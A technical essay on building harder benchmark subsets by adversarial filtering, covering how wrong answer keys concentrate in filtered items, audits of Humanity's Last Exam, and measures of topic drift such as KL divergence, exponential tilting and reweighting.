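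A better model makes this worse. If it solves 97% of the sound items, it misses only 29 of them, and the 30 wrong keys are now 51% of the subset. With a share *w* of wrong keys in the source and a success rate *a* on sound items, the share of wrong keys in the hard subset is

$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)(1-a)}$$

If the model's success rate is 99.5%, wrong answer keys from the source account for 86% of the hard subset.

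Repeated attempts, which remove unlucky misses, also raise the share of wrong keys. Take the earlier example, with half the sound items solved 90% of the time and half 20% of the time, and add the 30 wrong keys:

| Items kept | Usually solved | Rarely solved | Wrong key | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed once | 49 | 388 | 30 | 6% |
| Missed 3 times in a row | 0 | 248 | 30 | 11% |
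| Missed 16 times in a row | 0 | 14 | 30 | 69% |

Keeping only the items a model fails on all three attempts removes those it missed by chance. Requiring sixteen failures also removes most of the hard items, because the model solves them one time in five, but items with wrong answer keys remain. Requiring every model on a panel to fail has the same side effect, since each extra model is another chance to solve a sound item.

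The assumption that the model never matches a wrong key is too strict. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks by hand. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, so 9% were faulty. Leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K at the time, so if the sample is typical, they must have given the recorded answer to at least four in nine of the faulty questions. This is plausible because a badly worded question can still point towards the answer its writer had in mind. If the filtering model matches the key on 40% of the faulty items, the 24% and 51% above fall to 16% and 38%, but the share still rises as the model improves.

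On most of the fifteen benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues traced more than half of the models' errors to faulty items and the rest to real mistakes. For example, most of the models they tested in January 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", where they had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. On most of the benchmarks, no model answered every sound question correctly, so a saturated benchmark can still contain genuinely hard items, but a filter alone will not separate them from the faulty ones.

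### Unconfirmed errors in Adversarial NLI

Adversarial collection has the same problem, because a worker who writes down the wrong label has also "fooled" the model. In Adversarial NLI, the workers who checked the apparent errors left many of them unconfirmed:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items the model apparently got wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors that checkers confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
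| Share of apparent errors left unconfirmed | 38% | 51% | 51% |

An unconfirmed error may still have the correct label. The checkers may have misread the passage, or careful people may disagree about the sentence, as they often do about the natural language inference items that strong filters keep. But the checkers' verdicts are informative. Nie and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of confirmed and unconfirmed errors, and the confirmed ones helped much more. In the later rounds, models trained on the unconfirmed errors performed at chance.

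The change between rounds fits the arithmetic. As a share of all items the workers wrote, unconfirmed errors fell only from 11.4% in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2, while confirmed errors fell from 18.3% to 8.1%. The model improved, but people kept writing doubtful items at nearly the same rate, so these became a larger share of the model's errors. Even among the confirmed items, the expert who tagged a sample from each round judged 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

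### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is especially vulnerable to wrong keys, because its questions are at the edge of what specialists know and few people can check them. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts to stump the models had a wrong key, that would be 2,100 attempts, equal to 16% of the 13,000 questions that got past them. This is a rough guide, since some attempts were rewordings of the same question and expert reviewers later removed many questions. But the reviewers did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

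In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human review and AI analysis to audit the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

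Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews. Experts disagreed with the recorded answer on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects would be 25% if a single expert's disagreement counted against a question. Much of the gap between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore result from how much disagreement each required to call an answer wrong. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam they plan to keep revising.

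*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba project, is the largest audit and covers all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. The project also compared the recorded answer with eight attempts by each of several models, and in-house experts made the final decision. When a question seemed repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and an adjudicator chose between them or combined them. The audit passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

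One repaired question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. According to the answer key, it does not always accept, because different calculation routines on a graphics chip can give slightly different results. In theory it always does, so a model that understood the method would have been marked wrong.

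More than 668 questions originally had correct answers, because many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring. The change in models' scores is a better guide to how many repairs mattered. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall, from 33.4% to 43.3%, and 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, from 14.4% to 52.5%. If the whole gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the test. The other models typically gained 7 to 10 points overall, and most of their figures imply nearly the same share.

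After the repairs, GPT-5.2 did better on the repaired questions than on the others, where its score works out at about 40%, and the other models show the same pattern. This suggests that many of the repaired questions had been in the exam because they were faulty, not because they were unusually hard. However, model answers helped to identify and repair the faults, so an item was more likely to attract attention if the models disagreed with its key than if they agreed with a wrong key. This probably inflates the gains somewhat.

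The audit left most of the doubtful physics questions as uncertain, but physicists with more time settled many. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 multi-step physics problems from Humanity's Last Exam for an experiment on AI models that check reasoning. They found that the recorded answer was wrong or physically impossible in 16 of them (16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 25%), and reported these to the organisers.

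They also dropped 11 questions for other faults, such as allowing more than one defensible answer. One asked how long a material lasts under repeated stress, which depends on a maximum number of stress cycles that the question doesn't give. The answer key is based on ten million, but one million is just as standard. They corrected and kept 14 of the 16 questions with faulty answers, so those 14 are separate from the 11 dropped, and at least 25 of the 99 questions had some defect.

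### Sampling again, and certifying that a question is hard

Repeated sampling is the easiest way to check whether a model missed an item by chance, but it only works if the attempts can differ. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that repeating a test of tool use gives almost no new information at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. It recommends using the compute for reworded prompts, more items or a check of the grader instead. A benchmark builder who keeps items that a model missed sixteen times at temperature 0 learns little more from the repeats than from the first miss. Some verdicts do still change at this setting. When Xu and colleagues ran 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature 0, 8% of the verdicts changed if the server handled 64 requests at once, and 2% changed if it handled one at a time.

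Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown (2026), in *QuickScope*, treat the problem as one of statistical proof. Their tool works on templates, each of which can generate any number of questions of one type with different names and numbers. It repeats the following steps:

1. Generate a fresh question from a template, put it to the model and record whether the answer is right.
2. Update the template's estimated failure rate and the confidence interval around it.
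3. Choose the next templates to test, favouring those with a high failure rate and those whose rate could still turn out to be high. At intervals, add new templates.
4. Certify a template as hard when the lower end of its interval passes a threshold, such as 90%, and spend the remaining budget on the others.

By a simple calculation, a template would have to produce 29 failures in a row before the one-sided 95% lower bound on its failure rate passed 90%. After one failure in one attempt, the lower bound is 5%.

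Lundy and colleagues compared QuickScope with testing templates at random on three benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 nano and 20,000 model calls per run. They then re-tested the templates that each method ranked hardest until each template had at least 200 attempts. Some templates that had looked hard in the random search's small samples "regressed toward moderate difficulty", as expected from the example at the start of this section. On two of the benchmarks, QuickScope's top ten templates averaged failure rates above 99%, compared with less than 98% for the random search. That gap is small, but there was a stronger result on the same two benchmarks, where the re-tested failure rate of every one of the top 100 templates fell inside the interval that QuickScope had calculated for it.

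The hardest templates can also be near-copies of one another. On the DyVal benchmark, the tool certified 81 templates, all of them arithmetic. When Lundy and colleagues penalized similarity to templates already certified, the tool certified only 46, but six of these were about linear equations.

QuickScope cannot be applied directly to a fixed item, which has no fresh versions to draw. A confidence interval also cannot distinguish a hard template from a broken one. If the program that calculates a template's answers has a bug, the model will fail almost every time, and QuickScope will quickly certify the template as hard. On a multiple-choice item with four options, a failure rate well above 75% points to either a tempting wrong option or a wrong key. A model that guesses matches a wrong key a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the right answer hardly ever does.

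### Solving the items again without the key

To find wrong keys, someone has to work out the answers independently. For *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the decisions of a given character, three experts who had not helped to build the test answered 176 of its items with the key hidden. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 items, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert, who knew the keyed answers, then compared the options on those 19 items and confirmed every key. The 176 items were a balanced sample of the whole test, so the result is weak evidence about the keys of the items an adversarial filter would keep.

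Hiding the key matters because a reviewer who sees it may accept it too readily. Yeadon and colleagues measured this effect in seven AI models by giving them physics solutions that contained an error and ended in a wrong answer. When told that this answer was known to be correct, the models reported an error 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When given a sound solution and a false "correct" answer that contradicted it, they reported errors 58 points more often. A builder who shows a model the key when asking it to check an item may mostly learn whether the solution agrees with the key.

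Blind solving takes a lot of work, so builders usually start by checking the items that models miss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and re-examined every question that at most one model answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions from one high-school exam. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other re-examined questions were difficult, needed an image, or referred to an earlier question that the model had not been shown.

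Vendrow and colleagues looked more widely, inspecting every question that at least one model missed. They note that this overlooks a faulty question if all the models give the recorded answer. That limitation matters little for a hard subset, because the filter would already have deleted such a question. Checking the misses also takes less reading: in the example with the 97% model, a reviewer will see all 30 wrong keys by reading the 59 items in the hard subset, rather than all 1,000 in the source.

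But reviewing only the misses makes the corrections one-sided. Fixing a wrong key among them tends to raise the models' scores, while wrong keys that the models match stay in the source and inflate scores there. A builder who plans to compare the hard subset with its source should also have reviewers check a random sample of the items that the filtering model got right.

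## Why a harder subset is usually less representative

Keeping only the items that the filtering model misses changes a test's mix of topics, even if every answer key is right and every miss reflects real difficulty. The model does worse on some topics than on others, and those topics make up a larger share of the hard subset than of the source.

### How failure rates change the topic mix

Suppose topic *c* makes up a share *p(c)* of a source corpus of *N* items, and the filtering model gets a share *r(c)* of that topic wrong. It then misses *N p(c) r(c)* items in the topic. Over all topics it misses *N r* items, where *r* is the overall failure rate, the sum of *p(c) r(c)*. Dividing one by the other gives the topic's share of the hard subset:

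$$q(c)=\frac{p(c)\,r(c)}{r}$$

So a topic's share changes by the factor *r(c)/r*. Putting that factor into the formula for KL divergence gives the drift of the subset's topic mix from the source's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q(c)\,\ln\frac{r(c)}{r}$$

This is zero only if every topic has the same failure rate. Take a source of 1,000 items in four subjects:

| Topic | Items in source | Failure rate | Items missed | Share of source | Share of hard subset |
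|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 400 | 10% | 40 | 40% | 18% |
| Chemistry | 300 | 30% | 90 | 30% | 41% |
| History | 200 | 20% | 40 | 20% | 18% |
| Law | 100 | 50% | 50 | 10% | 23% |
| All | 1,000 | 22% | 220 | 100% | 100% |

Law grows from 10% of the test to 23%, and biology shrinks from 40% to 18%. The four terms of the sum are −0.1434, 0.1269, −0.0173 and 0.1866, so the drift is 0.153 nats.

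Only the ratios between failure rates affect the drift. If a better filtering model halves every rate, the hard subset shrinks to 110 items and the drift stays at 0.153. If it instead lowers every rate by 5 percentage points, the rates become 5%, 25%, 15% and 45%, and the drift rises to 0.262. The drift rises because 5 points is half of biology's original failure rate but a tenth of law's.

A low overall failure rate *r* also leaves more room for drift. No topic can have a failure rate above 100%, so the drift cannot exceed ln(1/*r*). A filtering model that misses 90% of the source can cause a drift of at most 0.105 nats, while one that misses 5% can cause up to 3.0. Filtering can therefore distort the topic mix most on saturated benchmarks, which are the ones that most need it.

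### How uneven difficulty is in practice

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, sorted the items of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks into groups and scored 36 open models on each group. We can work out from their tables what a filter would do. On MMLU's 102 college physics questions, Qwen3-8B gets 58% right overall, but 100% of the group on solid-state physics and 18% of a group labeled physics phenomena and applications. If Qwen3-8B were the filtering model, the hard subset would be the 43 questions it gets wrong. The phenomena group would grow from 17% of the test to 33%, solid-state physics would disappear, and the drift would be 0.20 nats, compared with about 0.04 for a random 43 of the 102 questions.

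The same model's accuracy varies much less across groups in other sources. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scores between 81% and 87% in all seven groups, and filtering would cause a drift of only about 0.003 nats. College biology falls in between, with scores from 80% to 92%. Filtering it would leave 19 questions with a drift of 0.06 nats, about the same as for 19 questions chosen at random.

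The way the items were grouped may exaggerate the unevenness. Uzunoğlu and colleagues put two items together if a model gave similar probabilities to possible next words for both, so a group may partly collect questions that this kind of model finds equally hard. But Gemma 3 27B, from a different developer, also got all the solid-state questions right and only 41% of the phenomena group, so the difference is not specific to Qwen.

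Harmony is a benchmark score that is highest when the topic groups are equally large and the model does equally well on all of them. It is a poor guide to how much a filter would change the mix of topics. Qwen3-8B has a Harmony of 0.815 on college physics and 0.784 on college biology, although its accuracy varies far more between groups in physics. The formula measures each group's distance from the average relative to the typical spread between groups, so the same distance counts for less when scores are widely scattered. Failure rates by topic are more useful for anyone planning to filter.

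### Quotas and weights

If a subset contains only missed items and keeps the source's topic proportions, its size is limited by the topic with the lowest failure rate. In the example, biology makes up 40% of the source and the filtering model missed only 40 biology questions, so the subset can have at most 100 items: 40 in biology, 30 in chemistry, 20 in history and 10 in law. Matching the topic mix means dropping 120 of the 220 hard items. In general, the maximum size is the number of source items, *N*, times the lowest failure rate. In the college physics example the maximum is zero, because Qwen3-8B missed no solid-state physics questions.

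There is no need to go all the way. These are the all-missed subsets with the least drift at each size:

| Items | Biology | Chemistry | History | Law | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 150 | 40 | 55 | 37 | 18 | 0.039 |
| 200 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 0.105 |
| 220 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0.153 |

Dropping 70 hard items removes three quarters of the drift. Another option is to fill the quotas with items the filtering model solved. A subset of 220 with the source's proportions would need 48 solved biology questions and 4 solved history questions, and the filtering model would score 24% on it instead of zero.

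Some builders use equal quotas. *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, takes the 400 hardest items from each of its 13 tasks, 5,200 in all. No task disappears, but every task gets the same share of the subset, regardless of its share of the source. In the four-topic example, taking 40 missed items from each topic would produce a drift of 0.122 nats, hardly better than using no quotas, because law would still grow from 10% to 25% of the items.

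Weighting the items wastes less data than imposing quotas. The builder can keep all 220 missed items and count each biology question 2.2 times and each law question 0.44 times, so that every topic contributes to the score in proportion to its share of the source. Weighting makes a score noisier. By the usual formula for weighted samples, these 220 items are about as informative as 161 unweighted ones, which is still more than the 100 that strict quotas leave.

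### Exponential tilting

With quotas, the builder fixes the topic mix and accepts the resulting difficulty. The builder can also fix the difficulty and look for the mix closest to the source. The difficulty of a mix is the rate at which the filtering model would miss fresh items drawn from the topics in those proportions, which is the sum of *q(c) r(c)* over topics. The source has a difficulty of 22%.

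The problem is then to minimise KL(*q* ‖ *p*) while holding the average failure rate at some target and making the shares add up to 1. With a multiplier λ for the first condition and ν for the second, setting the derivative for each topic to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}+1-\lambda\,r(c)-\nu=0$$

and solving for *q(c)* gives

$$q(c)=\frac{p(c)\,e^{\lambda r(c)}}{\sum_{c'}p(c')\,e^{\lambda r(c')}}$$

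Exponential tilting multiplies each topic's share of the source by exp(λ × the topic's failure rate), then rescales the shares to sum to one. At λ = 0 the mix is the same as the source's. As λ rises, the harder topics gain share, and at very large values nearly all of the subset comes from the hardest topic. The builder raises λ until the average failure rate reaches the target. No other mix with the same average failure rate has a smaller KL divergence from the source.

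| Mix | Biology | Chemistry | History | Law | Average failure rate | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (λ = 0) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 22% | 0 |
| Tilted, λ = 1.76 | 32% | 34% | 19% | 16% | 25% | 0.027 |
| Tilted, λ = 3.84 | 22% | 36% | 16% | 26% | 29% | 0.143 |
| All missed items | 18% | 41% | 18% | 23% | 29% | 0.153 |

Raising the average by 3 points requires 0.027 nats of drift in the topic mix, and raising it by 7 requires about five times as much. The plain filter's drift is 0.153 nats, close to the minimum of 0.143 for its level of difficulty. Choosing topics differently would therefore gain little here, and a builder who wants less drift has to accept easier topics.

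The same formula applies to single items. Each item's probability of being drawn is proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{difficulty}}$, where difficulty can be the share of a panel of models that miss the item. At λ = 3, an item that every model misses is about 20 times as likely to be drawn as one that no model misses. Easy items become rare but can still be drawn, which matters for correcting the scores later.

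### Drift without extra difficulty

Tilting reaches a given difficulty with the least drift from the source, but drift does not always make a test harder. In *Splytters*, Larson and Shah (2026) present a software library with 31 ways to split a dataset into training and test items, many of them meant to make the test as unlike the training data as possible. They tried eight of these on five text-classification datasets, using sentence embeddings and a simple linear classifier, and compared the results with a random split.

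Most of the divisions made the test harder. Testing on the items farthest from the centre of the embeddings lowered accuracy by 29.1 points on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled positive or negative. Another method, which divides the data where the two sides are least similar, lowered accuracy by 36.1 points on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, but by 0.0 points on SST-2. Yet a second classifier could tell the SST-2 training sentences from the test sentences almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The method had mostly separated short sentences from long ones, 7.2 words on average against 15.3, and the sentiment classifier was about equally accurate on both.

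Larson and Shah compare test items with training items, but a filtered subset can likewise differ from its source in length, style or topic without being harder. A large divergence alone is therefore not evidence that a filter has found difficult items. Larson and Shah recommend reporting accuracy on each set along with the dissimilarity.

### Why weights cannot bring back the easy items

Reweighting a hard subset can restore the source's topic mix but not the score on the source. In the four-topic example, the filtering model solves 78% of the source but scores zero on the missed items in every topic, so any set of weights gives it a score of zero.

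Any other model's score on the source is 0.22 × *H* + 0.78 × *E*, where *H* is its score on the items that the filtering model missed and *E* is its score on the items that the filtering model solved. The hard subset measures only *H*. If *H* is 50%, the score on the source could be anything from 11% to 89%. A strong model probably solves most of the easy items, which would narrow this range, but results on the hard subset can't confirm that.

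Weighting works as long as every level of difficulty still has items. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates each question's difficulty from past runs, divides the questions into roughly equal groups from easy to hard, and keeps the question nearest the middle of each group, weighted by the group's share of the benchmark. Kelly and colleagues also kept every level when they chose which fifth of their test to publish. They grouped 136 base prompts by type of ability and by difficulty, then took from each group the prompts that best separated strong models from weak ones. Model rankings on this fifth had a correlation of 0.97 with rankings on the whole test. Neither subset was designed to be harder than its source.

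Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, tested whether weights can also undo a deliberate shift towards hard items. They used three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The difficulty of an image was the average error of a group of earlier models on it. From each collection they built three harder versions:

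- half the images drawn at random, and half the hardest available;
- the same, but with equal numbers of hard images from every class;
- the same as the first, but with the easiest images removed from the random half.

They trained two neural networks, one small and one larger, on each version and tested them on held-out images from it. Then they split the test images into five levels of difficulty, measured accuracy at each level, and averaged the five figures using the original collection's share of images at each level. If the method works, this average should match the network's actual score on the original collection. These are the results for the small network on Fashion-MNIST, in percent:

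| Harder version | Score on the harder version | Score recovered by weighting | Actual score on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half hardest | 57.3 | 74.3 | 75.1 |
| Half hardest, equal numbers per class | 65.4 | 78.8 | 75.0 |
| Half hardest, easiest removed | 53.5 | 69.7 | 69.9 |

For the first version, the recovered score was within 0.8 points of the actual score for both networks on all three collections. Weighting also helps to separate the effect of a harder test from that of a worse model. The small network scored 78.3% when trained and tested on ordinary Fashion-MNIST images, and 57.3% when trained and tested on the half-hardest version. About 3 of the 21 points lost came from the network getting worse at the original task, and the other 18 came from the harder test.

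The method assumes that, within each level of difficulty, the images in the harder version are a random sample of the original's. Balancing the classes violated this assumption because some classes have many more hard images than others, and the recovered score was 3.8 points too high. When the harder version has none of the easiest images, accuracy on them can't be measured, so any recovered score includes a guess about it. The figures in the last row are close, but that guess was unusually safe because ordinary networks nearly always get the easiest original images right.

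A subset that keeps only the items one model missed breaks the condition in two ways. It has few or no easy items. Also, among items that, say, 30% of models miss, it keeps only those this model missed, which are not a random sample, especially for testing the model's close relatives. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing accuracy at each difficulty level instead of a single average, which at least shows readers where the subset has no items.

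The simplest fix is to keep some of the easy items. Suppose the builder adds 200 randomly chosen solved items to the 220 missed ones, and a new model gets 95% of the solved items and 50% of the missed ones right. Weighting these scores by each group's share of the source gives an estimated source score of 85%, with a margin of about 3 points either way, using 420 items instead of 1,000. The builder can still publish the hard-item score separately.

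### What a test without easy items can miss

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, worked out how much a change in the distribution of difficulty can distort a comparison between two models. They place every item on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and measure the mismatch between two sets by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that one set's items would have to move along the scale to match the other set. If one model's lead over the other changes at a rate of at most *L* per unit of difficulty, its lead on the two sets can differ by at most *L* times the Wasserstein distance.

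Suppose a source's items are spread evenly over the scale and the hard subset is the harder half. The average item has to move a quarter of the scale, so the distance is 0.25. If *L* is 40 percentage points, the lead on the subset is within 10 points of the lead on the source. A model that leads by 12 points on the source must also lead on the hard subset, but one that leads by 8 points may fall behind. The 10 points are an upper limit on how much the lead can change, and models will often keep their order even when the lead is smaller.

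They also prove that if a benchmark has no items in some part of the scale, no test on it can reliably detect an improvement confined to that part, however often the model repeats the items. The same holds for a decline. A new model could get much worse at the easier half of the task without its score on the hard subset changing.

Ordinary benchmarks also have gaps and uneven spreads in item difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the items in 25 benchmarks, using 12 models of very different strength for most of them, and measured how far each benchmark was from an even spread. In 10 of the 25, the distance was 0.10 or more. In 8, the widest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. These figures are sensitive to extreme items because each benchmark's scale runs from its easiest item to its hardest.

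Sun and colleagues show that if nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ, spreading items evenly across difficulties has the best worst case. By that standard, a source with mostly easy items is itself unbalanced, and a somewhat harder subset could be an improvement. Drift from the source is therefore a defect only to the extent that the source had the right mix of difficulties.

### Do the easy items belong in the test?

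Le Bras and colleagues argue that a large dataset has a head, where similar examples are plentiful, and a tail of rarer ones. A model can score well by learning biases that work in the head, and its score then exaggerates how well it can do the task. The AFLite filter is meant to remove those biases and leave the complexity of the tail. In their examples of monarch butterflies and chickadees from ImageNet, the photographs the filter deleted look much alike, while those it kept include a cocoon and birds in unusual poses. They conclude that the filtered set is a more accurate benchmark than the original.

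Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a valid test has to cover the full range of skills the task requires, and that filtering can remove a skill entirely because the filtering model already has it. They call filtering mode-seeking instead of mass-covering, because it concentrates the test on the kinds of item where one model fails and stops sampling the rest. They accept that filtering can remove items that are easy because of trivial artefacts, but hold that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark.

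They also object that a model can rise in the ranking just by making different errors from the filtering model, which rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better". Researchers could even do this deliberately, for example by pretraining a model only on data that the filtering model never saw.

The disagreement is about why the filtering model got the deleted items right. Deleting them loses little if the model used shortcuts, but it removes part of the subject if the model used the skill that the test is supposed to measure. AFLite's results include evidence for both, with a gain on a test of shortcuts and a loss on difficult photographs. The butterfly example doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a subset can have more varied pictures of each animal and still lose whole topics, as college physics would lose its solid-state questions.

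AFLite removes items whose answers can be predicted from other items, which is at least some evidence of a shortcut. Most recent filters instead remove items that a language model answers correctly. A correct answer isn't evidence of a shortcut, because the model may have solved an algebra problem by doing the algebra. Bowman and Dahl wrote before these filters were common, but their objection fits these filters better than it fits AFLite.

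Their own remedy is a large, carefully labelled test drawn from the ordinary distribution of the task, which is expensive to build. They note that such a test needs a few thousand items to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, and about a hundred times as many to detect one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors. The practical argument for hard items is that a test made of them can be much smaller. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that much of a benchmark's power to separate the leading models comes from a small set of items that stay unsolved for a long time, and that the useful part of the test changes as the models improve.

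A more modest approach is to use the hard subset as a stress test, to find out whether models still fail on certain items, without claiming to measure how good they are at the task. Phang and colleagues do not rule out adversarial tests but urge caution in using them to compare models. Bowman and Dahl see a place for adversarial competitions, in which people try to write valid items that fool each of several systems, and the systems are compared by how hard they are to fool. Because people target each system separately, no single model's failures decide what is in the test. Bowman and Dahl suggest holding these competitions occasionally and using an ordinary, unfiltered benchmark for the frequent comparisons in between.

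## Measuring drift from the source in embedding space

Without usable topic labels, a builder can measure a hard subset's drift from its source through embeddings, in five steps:

1. Embed the text of every item in the source with one model.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters of neighbouring items, or reduce the several hundred numbers per item to a few.
3. Estimate two distributions, one for the source and one for the hard subset.
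4. Compute a divergence between them.
5. Draw many random subsets of the same size from the source, repeat steps 3 and 4 on each, and see where the hard subset's figure falls among theirs.

The usual clustering method, k-means, starts with *K* centres placed at random. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The builder should cluster the source once and reuse those clusters in every comparison, because reclustering for each subset would add randomness.

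Merging clusters can never raise the KL divergence between two sets, so coarse clusters can hide drift. In the four-topic example, merging biology with law and chemistry with history would reduce the measured drift from 0.153 to 0.017 nats. Finer clusters can reveal more drift, but each contains fewer items, so chance differences grow.

### KL divergence on cluster shares, and its direction

Once every item has a cluster, the KL formula for topics applies unchanged, with *q(c)* as cluster *c*'s share of the hard subset and *p(c)* as its share of the source. The ceiling on drift, ln(1/*r*) for an overall failure rate *r*, carries over too. For a subset of *n* items from a source of *N*, it becomes

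$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\ln\frac{N}{n}$$

With 220 items out of 1,000, the ceiling is 1.51 nats.

The reverse direction, KL(*p* ‖ *q*), has no upper bound. If the hard subset loses a topic that makes up 2% of the source and keeps the others in proportion, KL(*q* ‖ *p*) is only 0.020 nats, but KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is infinite. People often avoid the infinity by adding a fraction of an item to the empty cluster, but the result then depends on the fraction chosen. In a subset of 220 items, adding half an item gives 0.026 nats and adding a thousandth gives 0.148.

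The two directions of KL divergence measure different faults. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compares machine-written text *Q* with human text *P*. KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) is large when the machine writes things people hardly ever write, and KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is large when it fails to produce things people do write. A hard subset *q* contains only items from its source *p*, so the main danger is lost coverage, which KL(*q* ‖ *p*) reflects only weakly. It therefore helps to list the emptied clusters too. If the lost topic had 20 items, a random sample of 220 from the 1,000 source items would miss all of them less than 1% of the time, so its absence is good evidence of drift even when KL(*q* ‖ *p*) is only 0.020 nats.

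The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing both distributions with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds one bit, or 0.69 nats. However, it compares each distribution with the average of the two, which shrinks the measured differences. The lost topic produces only 0.007 nats, and the four-topic example falls from 0.153 nats under KL to 0.038 under JS. A reader used to KL values who sees an unlabeled JS value will think the subset is much closer to its source than it is.

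Some builders compare the hard subset with the leftover items instead of the whole source. If there is any drift, this gives a larger KL divergence, because the source includes the subset. If the subset is a fraction *f* of the source, the divergence from the leftovers is at least 1/(1 − *f*) times the divergence from the source. In the four-topic example, the divergence is 0.268 nats from the leftovers and 0.153 nats from the source.

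*Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection* (Iyer, 2026) reports both figures for 12 rules that pick subsets from artificial data with clusters of unequal size and some isolated outliers. The figure against the leftovers was higher for all 12 rules. It was 0.076 compared with 0.067 for one rule, and 0.218 compared with 0.046 for another.

Iyer's results also include two opposite distortions with almost the same KL divergence from the full data. One rule picked rare items at about half their share of the data, giving a divergence of 0.047, while another picked them at nearly four times their share, giving 0.046. The cluster shares should be reported with the divergence because they show whether rare items were under- or over-represented.

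### The noise floor

A random subset also differs from its source, just by the luck of the draw. For *n* items and *K* clusters, the average KL divergence of a random subset is approximately

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

This follows from the standard result that 2*n* times the divergence behaves like a chi-squared variable with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is *K* − 1.

| Items in subset | 4 clusters | 10 clusters | 50 clusters |
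|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.245 |
| 220 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The four-topic example has 220 items, and its 0.153 nats is more than twenty times the noise floor. With 100 items in 50 clusters, 0.153 nats would be less than chance usually produces.

The formula assumes a source much larger than the subset and several expected items in each cluster. When the subset is a fraction *f* of the source, the floor is about 1 − *f* times the formula's value, because a sample containing much of the source cannot differ from it as much. When clusters have few expected items, the floor is higher than the formula's value. For 100 items in 50 equal clusters, the true average is about 0.28 nats.

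Drawing random subsets makes the formula unnecessary and works for every measure in this section. The builder draws, say, 1,000 random subsets the same size as the hard subset, measures each in the same way, and counts how many drift at least as far as the hard subset. If none does, chance alone would produce that much drift less than about once in a thousand draws. This is a permutation test, since picking a random subset is equivalent to shuffling the labels "kept" and "left over" among the source's items.

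Comparing a hard subset with only one random subset is not enough, since the hard subset may do better just because the random one is poor. *HoloCosm* (2026) shortened three benchmarks to between 10% and 50% of their length by picking items at random, ten times for each setting. On average, the random selections reproduced the full benchmark's results well, but individual selections varied substantially in quality.

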